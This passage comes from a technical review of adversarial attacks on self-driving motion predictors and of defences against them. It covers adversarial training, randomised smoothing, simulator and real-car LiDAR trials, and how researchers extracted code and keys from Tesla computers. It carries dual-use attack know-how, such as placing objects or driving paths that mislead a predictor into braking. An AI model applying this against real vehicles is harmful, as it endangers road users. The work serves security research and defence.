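A car that tracks 20 vehicles and checks each one every three seconds would get more than 100 false alarms a minute. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector would have to flag fewer than one normal path in a million. False alarms do limited harm if the car only smooths the path in response, but this detector raises too many to justify braking or reporting another driver.

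Even the 88% may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who could restrict the search to paths with less variation in acceleration and accept a somewhat weaker attack. SA-Attack's smoother paths might also escape detection more often, since their accelerations stay within 1.8 m/s².

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training process itself. Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average error on recorded scenes as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst errors within the budget:

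$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in C} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the designer solves the outer minimisation. In practice, the designer takes a batch of scenes, runs a few steps of PGD against the current model, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered scenes, and repeats this with the next batch. Adversarial training was the main defence that withstood the tests by Athalye and colleagues.

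Gradients make this computationally practical. Particle swarm optimisation may harm a motion predictor as much as PGD does, but it can take 1,000 runs of the model per scene, whereas the training described below uses two gradient steps.

A model can become robust in a useless way, by ignoring its input. If the toy predictor gave the car's velocity half its proper weight, its forecast would be $4x_0-3x_{-1}$, and the largest error from 0.2 m shifts would fall from 2.6 m to 1.4 m. But the forecast for a car driving at a steady 10 m/s would be 15 m short after three seconds.

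*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates an extreme case with a network trained to complete a handwritten digit from its top-left quarter. When trained on attacked quarters, the network stopped using them and drew the same digit for every input.

They also found masked gradients in motion prediction. Many predictors draw random numbers to generate several possible futures, and the randomness obscures the gradient, so plain adversarial training uses weak attacks. Their method, RobustTraj, replaces the random draw with its most likely value while computing the attack. It also trains on unaltered scenes, penalises large changes in the model's internal representation, and adds artificial but drivable paths to the data.

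They tested the method on nuScenes, with an attacker who knows the parameters and runs 20 steps of PGD. For AgentFormer and a 1 m budget, the errors were as follows (ADE of the best of five forecasts):

| Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 m | 8.57 m |
| Augmentation and smoothing, from Zhang and colleagues | 2.13 m | 6.62 m |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.56 m | 6.81 m |
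| RobustTraj | 1.95 m | 2.86 m |

Most of the improvement over plain adversarial training seems to come from the better gradient. On a smaller version of AgentFormer, replacing the random draw reduced the error under attack from 9.20 m to 4.35 m, and the other changes together lowered it to 3.82 m. This is the clearest evidence that white-box analysis has improved a defence of motion predictors, because the same kind of training worked much better once the researchers knew why their attack was weak.

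The attacker in this test can shift every position by up to 1 m with no limit on acceleration, so part of the defence's gain comes from resisting paths that no car could drive. The defended model's error is also nearly the same with a 0.5 m budget (2.73 m) as with a 1 m budget. Athalye and colleagues list an attack that gains little from a larger budget as a sign of masked gradients. This evidence is weaker here because Cao, Xu and colleagues trained a separate model for each budget, but a particle swarm attack, which doesn't use gradients, would be a useful check.

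In AdvDO, Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer on adversarial trajectories that a real car could drive, and reported a 54% gain in robustness. The ADE under attack fell 25%, from 3.39 m to 2.54 m. The ADE without an attack was 1.83 m, so the 54% appears to be the share of the error added by the attack that the training removed. In normal traffic, the share of forecasts that strayed too far from the true path rose from 28.2% to 35.1%, and the share that left the road rose from 4.7% to 8.1%.

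They also trained a model on the earlier, less realistic attack by Zhang and colleagues. This model had an error of 2.72 m under that attack, compared with 2.34 m for a model without a defence. The model trained on drivable attacks did better against both kinds of attack. So an accurate account of what the attacker can do also matters for the defence, and knowing the model's parameters doesn't make up for an inaccurate account.

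Zhang and colleagues decided against adversarial training partly because they expected it to work only against the attack goal used in training. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, tested this with three goals: a large ADE, a sideways error and an error along the road. They gave the predictor an intermediate layer that represents whether the car is going straight, left or right, and how closely it follows the car ahead. Where the recordings show the correct values for this layer, training also penalises changes that an attack makes to it. The attacker has full knowledge and a 1 m budget.

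Training against one attack goal also helped against the others. Training only on ADE attacks reduced the error along the road from 3.78 m to 1.45 m, while standard adversarial training reduced it from 3.59 m to 2.66 m. Jiao and colleagues report overall reductions of 32 to 73%, but their ADE figures for Apolloscape (3.93 m to 2.90 m) give a reduction of 26%. The normal ADE rose by 5% on Apolloscape, 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2.

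They also compared adversarial training with training on random shifts of the same maximum size. Standard adversarial training did better in eight of nine comparisons, but for ADE attacks on Argoverse 2, random shifts gave a slightly smaller error (3.52 m against 3.67 m). Training on calculated attacks usually works better than training on random shifts, but the advantage can be small when the rest of the method is basic.

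### Averaging over noise

Every result so far depends on the attack the testers used. Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee instead. The car adds random noise to the observed path, runs the predictor, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. Its final forecast is the median or mean of these predictions.

A small shift of the input can't change the median much. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and 84% of the noisy forecasts lie to the right of some line. Shifting the input by a total distance of $\sigma$ moves the centre of the noise, but the old and new clouds of noisy inputs overlap so much that at least 50% of the forecasts must still lie to the right of the line. The median therefore can't cross it. In general, for every shift $\delta$ of total length $R$ or less, the smoothed forecast $\tilde f$ obeys

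$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;\tilde f(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(x).$$

Here $q_p(x)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts falls, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $R=\sigma$, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

This bound is a certificate that covers every shift of the stated size, including sensor errors, even if the attacker knows the parameters and $\sigma$. But a car can only estimate the percentiles from a limited number of draws. An attacker who could foresee those draws might exploit them, so the car should use fresh random numbers each time.

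For the toy predictor, the certificate for a total shift of 0.1 m is 0.92 m, exactly the largest error such a shift can cause. Smoothing doesn't change this predictor, because it is linear and the noise averages out. Smoothing does help with neural networks, where a few unusual inputs can produce extreme forecasts that have little effect on the median.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues applied the method to three pedestrian path predictors in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), with $R$ set to 0.1 m. With the smallest noise, the normal FDE rose by 1 to 6%. In their main comparison, the normal FDE after smoothing was 1.14 to 1.23 m, and the certified FDE, the largest that any permitted shift could cause, was 2.0 to 2.1 m. About 10% of forecasts collided with another pedestrian's path, but a neighbour lay inside the certified region in 49 to 57% of cases. A planner that avoided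 the whole region would often stop or swerve unnecessarily.

A filter that removes some of the noise before prediction made the regions about a third smaller at the same accuracy. With 100 draws, a forecast took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, so computing time does not necessarily rule out the method.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify something different: that the error stays below a chosen threshold. If a share $p$ of the noisy inputs gives forecasts within the threshold, then at least half will still do so after any shift up to

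$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The researchers tested smoothed versions of Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MemoNet and MID on two pedestrian datasets, mostly with a threshold of 2 m for the best of 20 forecasts. They used 10,000 draws per scene and corrected for sampling error. The certificates hold for any attacker, but the researchers also ran PGD against the original models. Up to the largest certifiable shift, the share of scenes with a certificate for the smoothed model was higher than the share in which the original model withstood PGD.

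On the first set of recordings, Trajectron++ had an ADE of 0.29 m without smoothing and 0.26 m when smoothed with 1 m of noise. MemoNet's error rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m. Zhang, Jin and colleagues suggest that the gains come from grouping similar forecasts, which discards stray ones. The test also uses the group closest to the true future, which favours a method with a very large pool of forecasts.

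These certificates can test a model on recordings, but a car couldn't compute them while driving, because they compare forecasts with the true future, which the car doesn't yet know. Bahari and colleagues' bounds for a single forecast surround the forecast itself, so a car could compute them while driving.

For vehicles, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested smoothing in March 2026 without certificates, which they leave for future work. They averaged 20 noisy forecasts and added the noise either to the car's positions or to its steering and acceleration. The table shows some of the better settings, all with the smallest noise, against a white-box attack with a 1 m budget:

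| Predictor and dataset | Noise added to | No attack: before → after | Under attack: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, simulator turns | Positions | 0.47 → 0.47 m | 2.06 → 2.02 m |
| ADAPT, simulator turns | Controls | 1.17 → 1.16 m | 2.95 → 1.43 m |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Controls, also in training | 0.12 → 0.38 m | 6.34 → 1.10 m |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | Controls | 0.54 → 0.49 m | 0.75 → 0.57 m |

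Other settings made predictions worse. Strong noise on the controls raised Trajectron++'s error on roundabouts under a 0.25 m attack from 5.0 m to 10.6 m. Strong noise on positions raised ADAPT's error on the simulator turns from 1.2 m to 6.6 m even without an attack.

The attack may also have been too weak. On the simulator turns, smoothed ADAPT had an error of 1.56 m when the attack budget was 0.5 m, but only 1.43 m when it was 1 m. The true worst case can't shrink when the budget grows, so PGD must have missed paths that would have done more harm. With strong noise on positions, the attacks made ADAPT's forecasts more accurate. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues don't describe averaging the gradient over the noise, which an adaptive attacker would do against a random defence.

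### Certified sizes and attack budgets

A certificate limits the Euclidean length of the shift across all positions, while attack budgets usually limit each position separately. An attacker who moves each of $n$ positions by $\epsilon$ produces a shift of length $\epsilon\sqrt n$, so a certificate must reach that length to cover the whole budget.

| Attack or certificate | Positions | Shift of each position, if equal | Total |
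|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: 1 m budget, nuScenes | 4 | 1 m | 2 m |
| Attack: 0.2 m budget, Apolloscape | 6 | 0.2 m | 0.49 m |
| Certificate: Bahari and colleagues | 9 | 0.03 m | 0.1 m |
| Certificate: TrajRS, all forecasts in one scene | 8 | 0.26 m | 0.73 m |
| Certificate: TrajRS, best of 20, noise of 1 m | 8 | up to 1.1 m | up to about 3.2 m |

The certificates from Bahari and colleagues cover errors of a few centimetres per position, far below the usual attack budgets. Those from TrajRS reach the size of a 1 m budget, but only with noise of 1 m. A pedestrian walks about half a metre between two recorded positions, so that much noise hides most of the information about speed in any single noisy sample. The 3.2 m figure is also a maximum, which applies when every noisy forecast is within the threshold.

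That certificate covers only the best of 20 forecasts, but a planner doesn't know which one is best and may react to a wrong one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore also certified all of a model's forecasts together, for a few selected scenes. In one scene, Trajectron++ and MID reached the 0.73 m shown in the table with a threshold of 2 m. AgentFormer and MemoNet got no certificate at 2 m, and only 0.25 m and 0.17 m respectively at 3 m.

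These sizes don't carry over directly to vehicles, which move faster and can't jump sideways. A certificate also has to cover shifts that no car could make, so it may understate how well a predictor withstands an attack by a real driver.

### The cost in ordinary traffic

Defending a predictor against worst-case attacks, which may never occur, can make it less accurate on normal inputs, but the effect varies by method and model. Plain adversarial training raised AgentFormer's normal error by more than a third, while RobustTraj added only about 5% at the same budget. Smoothing tripled Trajectron++'s normal error on roundabouts but slightly improved ADAPT. When Cao and colleagues used AdvDO's drivable paths as extra training data, without trying to fool the model, AgentFormer's normal ADE fell from 1.83 m to 1.69 m.

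The earlier break-even formula puts the costs and benefits on one scale. The last column gives the share of forecasts that would have to be under attack for each defence to pay off, with equal damage per metre of error and a 1 m budget:

| Defence | Added normal error | Error removed under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, AgentFormer | 0.70 m | 1.76 m | 28% |
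| Jiao and colleagues, Argoverse 2 | 0.41 m | 1.85 m | 18% |
| Augmentation and smoothing, AgentFormer | 0.27 m | 1.95 m | 12% |
| Randomised smoothing, Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.26 m | 5.23 m | 5% |
| RobustTraj, AgentFormer | 0.09 m | 5.71 m | 1.6% |
| Randomised smoothing, ADAPT, roundabouts | −0.04 m | 0.18 m | None needed |

If only one forecast in a million is under attack, a metre of error under attack would have to do about 16,000 times as much damage as a metre of error in normal traffic to justify RobustTraj, and about 400,000 times as much to justify plain adversarial training. An attacker who chooses the moment can make an error unusually dangerous, but probably not that dangerous. At such a low rate of attack, a designer would want a defence that adds no error in normal traffic. So far, whether a defence achieves this depends on the model and the dataset.

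Designers can also adjust the balance between accuracy on normal scenes and accuracy under attack. When Jiao and colleagues mixed normal scenes into the attacked ones, the normal error on Argoverse 2 fell from 1.20 m to 1.07 m, while the ADE under attack rose from 2.67 m to 3.33 m. The undefended model's normal error was 0.79 m, so mixing removed only about a third of the normal error that the defence had added.

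The calculation leaves out any benefit against ordinary sensor errors, which occur on every drive. Bahari and colleagues ran a standard detector and tracker on a nuScenes scene and gave the resulting imperfect path to the original and smoothed models. The original model's forecast moved far from the one it made with the exact path, while the smoothed model's forecast stayed within its certified bounds. This was a single scene, so it isn't clear how often smoothing would help in normal driving.

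## Tests in simulators and on a real car

A wrong forecast is dangerous only if the victim's planner acts on it, and most of the experiments described so far tested only the forecast. A few groups also connected a planner to the attacked predictor, ran complete driving software in a simulator, or recorded sensor data from a moving car. Their attacks changed the victim's plans and caused simulated collisions, but nobody has yet shown a real self-driving car reacting to one in traffic.

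### Adding a planner

Cao and colleagues attached two planners to the predictors they attacked with AdvDO. One follows fixed rules and keeps to the centre of the lane. The other compares many possible paths and uses model predictive control (MPC), which picks the controls with the best predicted outcome over the next few seconds. They ran each planner both with a single 6-second plan, which the victim vehicle followed to the end, and with a new plan every half-second. The attacker knew the predictor's parameters and everyone's past and future paths.

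| Planner | Outcome | One 6-second plan | New plan every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Collision | 26 of 150 scenes | 12 of 150 |
| MPC | Collision | 10 of 150 | 7 of 150 |
| MPC | Left the road | 43 of 150 | 23 of 150 |

The rule-based planner never leaves the road, but it also can't dodge an oncoming car. Cao and colleagues give this as the reason for its extra collisions.

The fall from 26 collisions to 12 can't be credited to replanning alone, because the attack also changed between the two columns. Replanning should help, since a victim that gets a better forecast half a second later can abandon a bad plan. But against a victim that replans, one path had to mislead six forecasts in a row, which is harder than misleading one. The fall from 10 to 7 is small enough to be chance.

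Cao and colleagues also don't report how often the planners crashed or left the road without an attack, so a planner that left the road in 43 scenes may have done so in some of them anyway. The replayed traffic couldn't react to the victim. In one published example, the victim stops because of a false forecast and the car behind runs into it, whereas a human driver in that car might have braked.

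Cao and colleagues also weighted each forecast error by how strongly it would affect the victim's plan. For AgentFormer with a map, the attack raised ordinary ADE by 85% but weighted ADE by only 49%, so much of the added error evidently had little effect on the plan.

### False manoeuvres and Baidu Apollo

Zhang and colleagues calculated the 12 m/s² braking in their best-known example. The adversarial vehicle shifted its path by at most 0.5 m over three seconds, and the predictor forecast a lane change. The researchers then used planning logic such as Apollo's to work out how hard the victim would have to brake to stop before the two paths crossed. The result exceeds both the software's limit for normal driving and the acceleration of gravity. Few cars have tyres that could brake that hard, so the figure indicates the urgency of the false conflict for the planner rather than how hard a real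 car would have braked.

In another case, the attack hid the adversarial vehicle's actual move into the victim's lane. The victim recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds late, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 35 m in that time. The predictor was defended with augmented training data and smoothing, but these didn't help because the altered path was smooth. In a third case, a car about 10 m ahead varied its speed so that the predictor expected it to brake, and the planner decided to slow down. Smoothing was effective against this attack.

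Zhang and colleagues also reproduced a false lane change on Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL simulator, and the car braked. This is better evidence than the calculation because complete driving software produced the response, but they describe only one scene and do not report the braking force or the number of attempts.

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers that shares its first author with the 2022 attack, explains that Apollo uses the vulnerable kind of neural predictor only when the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo's forecast depends mainly on lane information. The attack may therefore work on Apollo only on some roads.

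### Searching without looking inside

A tester can check whether driving software will cause a crash without access to its internals. *AdvSim* (2021) treats the whole system as a black box. It changes the traffic around the victim, runs the system, scores the path that the victim plans, and uses the score to choose the next change. The search methods tested include random search, genetic algorithms and estimated gradients.

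Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, applied a search of this kind to an attacker who drives one car. They wanted manoeuvres that look innocent, so that the attacker would bear little of the blame. They took seven driving tasks from documents of the US road safety agency, wrote them as logical formulas and measured danger by distance and time to collision. They ran their program, Acero, against two driving systems, openpilot and Autoware, in the CARLA simulator, with physical limits on the manoeuvres. It found 219 attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware. In 73.3% of these attacks, the victim hit another vehicle, a pedestrian or a fixed object.

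These are counts of attacks found, not success rates, so they don't show how hard the attacks were to find. They also don't isolate motion prediction, since the victim may have crashed because of a fault in perception or planning. They do show that an attacker can find harmful manoeuvres without a predictor's parameters, but the attacker still needs a copy of the driving software to run in a simulator, which is far more access than a passing driver has.

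### Full knowledge without a full gradient

The attacker in Lou and colleagues' parked-car attack knows the victim's models in full but doesn't have its live sensor data. To improve the positions $L$ of the cardboard objects by gradient descent, this attacker would need to know how they affect the forecast $Y$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial L}=\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X}\cdot\frac{\partial X}{\partial B}\cdot\frac{\partial B}{\partial D}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial L},$$

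where $D$ is the LiDAR's point cloud, $B$ the detected boxes and $X$ the tracked path. If any one of these factors is missing, the attacker has no gradient for the whole chain.

The predictor supplies the first factor, $\partial Y/\partial X$. The steps before it are harder to differentiate. For example, the detector sorts laser points into grid cells about 10 cm wide. A small movement of an object often leaves its points in the same cells and changes almost nothing, while the detected box can jump when points cross into the next cell, so the attacker gets no useful gradient in either case.

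Lou and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. They used PGD on the predictor alone to find which error in the parked car's apparent position and heading would move the forecast into the victim's path. They then tested object positions on the detector to find ones that produced roughly that error. Although the attack is white-box, they measured its efficiency in queries. It caused more conflicts with 400 queries than simple random sampling did with 2,000, so having the gradient of one module reduced the number of queries by about four-fifths.

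In Lou and colleagues' tests on 100 nuScenes scenes, the false forecast crossed the victim's planned path in up to 63% of cases. They call this the collision rate, although no vehicles collided. They also examined 400 plans and classed more than half of the victim's responses as hazardous, but their thresholds were low. A plan counted as sudden braking if it fell 2 m short of the original, which a car would do over a three-second plan by slowing at less than 0.5 m/s².

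When Lou and colleagues computed the attack on Trajectron++ and used it against AgentFormer, the conflict rate reached at most 31%. That attack used 500 queries, while the 63% rate took 2,000, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of not knowing the predictor. But the attack on Trajectron++ reached about 40% with only 100 queries, which suggests that the change of predictor mattered. AgentFormer also seems harder to mislead in this way. When they attacked each predictor's input directly, the average distance between the forecast and the victim's plan fell from 6.3 m to 2.7 m for Trajectron++, but only to 3.9 m for AgentFormer.

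In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Yu, Han and colleagues extended the attack to mislead several successive forecasts. They chose 50 nuScenes scenes by hand and didn't test the attack on a real car. The table shows how often the false forecast crossed the victim's plan. Both columns use the object positions computed for Trajectron++.

| Method | Against Trajectron++ | Against AgentFormer |
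|---|---|---|
| Random search | 27% | 14% |
| Earlier attack, aimed at one moment | 42% | 28% |
| New attack, aimed at several moments | 64% | 26% |

The new attack no longer outperformed the earlier one when the victim used AgentFormer instead of Trajectron++, although it still changed the victim's plan slightly more on average (1.7 m against 1.4 m). Its better search may have exploited quirks of Trajectron++ that AgentFormer doesn't share.

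Even the 22-point lead against Trajectron++ is uncertain. Yu and colleagues chose the object positions with a particle swarm, and the conflict rate was 64% with 10 particles, 44% with 15 and 68% with 20. More particles should help the search, so the drop to 44% suggests that chance can shift the result by as much as the gap between the two methods.

Yu and colleagues also define white-box access loosely, as needing "all parameters or only APIs" of the predictor. Zhang and colleagues had used almost the same words, but assigned the parameters to white-box attacks and the APIs to black-box ones. Under the looser definition, someone who can only send inputs and read forecasts is a white-box attacker, even though Yu and colleagues' white-box method uses PGD, which needs a gradient. Their black-box attack is a transfer attack. A reader who compared papers by these labels alone could easily misjudge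 how much knowing the parameters helps an attacker.

### Trials with a car

Lou and colleagues also drove a LiDAR-equipped test car past a parked Tesla. They used one drive at 5 km/h to compute where the objects should go, then repeated the drive at 5 and 10 km/h with the objects in place. A trial succeeded if the victim's planned path moved by more than 1 m on average.

| Condition | Successful trials |
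|---|---|
| Computed positions, 5 km/h | 9 of 10 |
| Computed positions, 10 km/h | 9 of 10 |
| Positions found by random sampling | 6 of 10 |
| Random positions | 0 of 10 |
| Computed positions, objects 10 cm out of place | 3 of 5 |
| Computed positions, objects 30 cm out of place | 1 of 5 |
| Computed positions, victim's path 1 m to one side | 5 of 10 |

Lou and colleagues recorded the car's sensor data and fed it to the driving software afterwards, so the "sudden brakes" they report are changes in a plan that no vehicle carried out. They also note that the effect fades once the victim passes the chosen spot, and that a car that had braked might then resume normal driving.

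Even a test this small can show that an effect exists. In these trials, real reflections passed through the detector and tracker, which the experiments on recorded paths had bypassed, and still changed the plan. The ten failures with random positions make it unlikely that arbitrary clutter beside a parked car would have changed it.

The trials are much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere. If the 20 main trials were independent, 18 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and that range applies only to the same parked car, predictor and pair of speeds. The evidence that the method beats random sampling is also weak. On the side of the road where Lou and colleagues tested both, their method succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and random sampling in 6 of 10. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 30% of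 the time.

A car braking hard from 10 km/h stops within about half a metre, so slow trials are a poor measure of the danger to traffic behind. Speed also affects whether the attack works. The LiDAR scans ten times a second, and between scans the car travels 14 cm at 5 km/h but 1.4 m at 50 km/h. The attack is designed for one point on the road, and at 50 km/h the closest scan could be taken up to 70 cm from it.

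It isn't clear how much such a miss would weaken the attack. When Yu and colleagues ran the earlier attack on nuScenes with the victim 10 cm from the intended point, the average distance between the forecast and the victim's plan rose from 7.2 m to 10.3 m, compared with 8.9 m without any attack. Yu and colleagues' own attack got only slightly weaker, even at 1 m. Yet half of Lou and colleagues' car trials succeeded with the victim 1 m to one side. Lou and colleagues also simulated speeds of up to 1.5 times the recorded one on nuScenes, but only with artificial laser points.

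### What the test systems leave out

Apollo would probably ignore the false movement that these parked-car attacks depend on. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, Apollo smooths paths before prediction and may skip prediction for objects moving too slowly, so it wouldn't forecast a path for a parked car. They argue this from Apollo's design rather than from a new trial. If they are right, a rule that engineers added to handle noisy detections would stop even an attacker who knew every parameter.

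Many self-driving cars combine LiDAR with cameras and radar, but the test car relied on LiDAR to detect the parked vehicle. A camera might locate that vehicle correctly and outweigh the LiDAR's mistake. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors. They add that black-box versions of sensor attacks are usually weaker than white-box ones, and that prediction attacks lead to braking or a collision only in carefully designed scenes.

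Lou and colleagues tested several defences on their nuScenes scenes, where the undefended system had a conflict rate of 40%. Checking for heading changes that no car could make reduced it to 25%. Randomly switching off parts of the detector and combining five runs reduced it to 18%, but took much more computing time. Training the predictor on attacked inputs reduced it only to 35%. An existing detector of inconsistent movement flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. None of these tests used an adaptive attack.

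Testing a predictor alone can also miss weaknesses that appear in more realistic systems. Zhang, Luo and colleagues simulated an error of less than 1 m in the victim's estimate of its own position. This shifted every other vehicle's apparent path, and in one scene Trajectron++ wrongly forecast that another car would accelerate towards the victim. An attacker who could cause such an error, for instance with false satellite signals, wouldn't need to drive a special path or place anything on the road. The simulation shows only that the forecast is sensitive to this error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues say that real-world tests would be needed to judge whether the attack is feasible.

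## What outsiders have obtained from deployed driving systems

An attacker needs the predictor's parameters to run a white-box attack on a car in traffic. Lou and colleagues say the attacker could pick a victim that runs open-source software, reverse-engineer a car identical to the victim's, or trick the manufacturer's engineers into giving the models away. They cite no case of anyone obtaining a production car's models in any of these ways.

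The best-documented way to obtain parts of a driving system is to take apart an identical car. Security researchers have broken into several generations of Tesla's driving computer and recovered code, network layouts and encryption keys. None of the work described here shows a motion predictor recovered from a car on sale. Stealing a model by deceiving an engineer would be the least likely to become public, because the company would have little reason to announce it.

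### Open software with closed parts

Lou and colleagues give Autoware and Baidu Apollo as examples of open-source driving systems, whose models should be easier to get. Apollo matters most here because Baidu also used it in self-driving taxis in China (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022, *Play the Imitation Game*). Anyone could run Apollo's published predictor, and the group that reproduced a false lane change on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator did.

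However, Baidu had not published all the source code of its "open source" system. Zhang, Shen and colleagues studied the module that works out the car's position by combining satellite, laser and motion sensors. Baidu had released it only as compiled code, and they failed to recover its parameters from the program files. One of its developers told them that a specialised team had needed more than six months to tune it, and that Baidu's leadership had decided to keep current and future versions closed.

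The same commercial reasoning could apply to any other part that a company has spent months improving, including the predictor. An attacker who downloads a public predictor also has to find out whether the taxis run the same version with the same parameters. If they don't, the download is only a substitute model, and the attack becomes a transfer attack.

### What researchers recovered from Tesla's computers

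Tesla has changed its driving computer several times, and researchers have published work on most versions since 2016:

| Tesla hardware | Published work | What the researchers reported | Motion predictor shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (2017) | Tencent Keen Security Lab, March 2019 | Full control of the computer, program code, layouts of vision networks | No |
| 3 (2019) | TU Berlin, December 2023 | Program code, user data, cryptographic keys | No |
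| 4 (2023) | Kühnapfel and colleagues, undated | Keys, including the one that encrypts model weights | No |
| 2 and 2.5 (2016–17) | Conference talk, December 2025 | Ability to run their own code through a flaw that Tesla can't patch | No |

The most detailed account is Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), which examined a Model S running 2018 software. Tesla hadn't encrypted the software image, and the lab worked out how the car processed camera pictures and which networks it used. One large network did most of the visual processing, including finding lanes, and a small separate one detected from camera pictures whether the windscreen was wet.

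Even so, the lab treated these networks as black boxes. Tesla had converted their arithmetic to 8-bit integers and compiled some of its own layers into machine code, so the researchers couldn't load the networks into ordinary software and compute gradients. Instead, they fed altered pictures into the car's computer, read the outputs and searched with a particle swarm, a method that later worked against motion predictors. For one picture, the wetness score rose from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers started on a dry car.

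Keen Lab controlled the computer and had studied much of the vision software, but it could only query the model. Most academic papers assume almost the reverse. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that attackers in this literature most often have complete knowledge of the model but know the surrounding system only as a black box.

Each query took at least a second, because the lab had to send the picture to the car and wait for the result. That is too slow for some methods on images, but not on paths. The lane network used pictures of 1,280 by 960 pixels, so estimating one gradient by changing each pixel in turn would take about two weeks. At the same speed, the nine queries needed to estimate a motion predictor's gradient for one vehicle on nuScenes would take nine seconds, and a particle swarm with 1,000 queries would take about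 17 minutes. An attacker with the same access to a car that uses a learned motion predictor might therefore not need to extract the predictor's parameters.

The lab doesn't report finding such a predictor. It left the car's controller, which chose the path, largely unexamined because the controller had no direct contact with the sensors. Most of the controller's code handled strategy choices rather than computer vision.

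Keen Lab's work is still the closest real example of Lou and colleagues' second route, because the researchers used their own car to prepare attacks that didn't require breaking into the victim's. A picture on a roadside screen could start the wipers, and small stickers on the road led a car in Autosteer mode into the oncoming lane. According to the South China Morning Post, Tesla replied that the lane attack was "not a real-world concern" because a driver could take over at any time, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a taxi with no driver.

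Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin later took a Tesla Hardware 3 computer from a recent car, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024). In *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, they reported that they could extract any code and user data from the system. They also obtained a key that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers. Their summary says the hardware protects Autopilot's machine-learning models from competitors, but doesn't list any models among the recovered data.

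Hardware 4 protects the models more directly. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports that the car downloads its model weights in encrypted form and decrypts them only inside the secure memory of its AI processor. But the researchers say an attacker can extract the weight encryption key, and conclude that their attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights". They add that such access lets outsiders look for weaknesses to adversarial attacks. Skilled researchers with physical access to the computer therefore seem able to obtain the parameters of a current Tesla network, though the group's slides show no decrypted model.

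Encrypting the stored model adds a secret key, which the predictor itself lacks. If the key leaks, the manufacturer can encrypt the next download with a new one, but this doesn't protect weights that someone has already decrypted.

Kühnapfel and colleagues think outsiders are losing the chance to analyze these systems as manufacturers improve their protection. Older cars may remain open to analysis. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a talk from December 2025, describes a flaw in the permanent start-up code of a chip that Tesla used in Hardware 2 and 2.5, which no software update can remove. The talk's summary doesn't mention any recovered models.

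### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker who can't read the parameters might try to copy the model's behaviour. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) describe how attackers usually do this. They send many inputs to the target, record the answers and train a substitute on the pairs. This suits a model that a company rents out over the internet, because every customer can send inputs and receive answers. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which concern image classifiers. Their only example from autonomous driving is the localization study by Zhang, Shen and colleagues.

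*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao et al., 2025) discusses self-driving cars, but its example of an attacker copying a lane detector from a car's computer is hypothetical. It also notes that some protections, such as disguising the model's structure, can slow the model too much for a system that has to react in time.

A car in traffic gives no such answers, because the tracked paths $x$ and the forecast $f(x)$ stay inside its computer. A bystander sees only what the car does, which is roughly

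$$u = g\big(f(x),\,z\big),$$

where $g$ is the planner and $z$ stands for everything else that affects it, such as traffic lights, the route and the road surface. Many different forecasts lead to the same $u$. If the planner would brake for any forecast that enters its lane, the bystander can't tell a forecast that enters by 10 cm from one that enters by 2 m.

Suppose the victim brakes whenever the toy predictor's forecast, $7x_0-6x_{-1}$, moves at least 1.85 m to the left. An attacker who could replay the same encounter would find that the victim starts to brake when the latest position shifts 0.26 m left, or when the previous position shifts 0.31 m right. Starting from a range of 1 m and halving it each time, the attacker would need seven encounters to find each limit to within a centimetre.

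An attacker can calculate from the ratio of the two limits that the latest position counts 7/6 as much as the previous one, but not that the weights are 7 and 6, because a predictor with weights of 14 and 12 and a planner that brakes at 3.7 m would behave in exactly the same way. This hardly matters to an attacker who only wants the car to brake, since the two limits are enough to determine which movements work.

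On a real road, though, the attacker can't replay an encounter exactly, and limits measured in one scene may not hold in the next.

### A copy made from a following car

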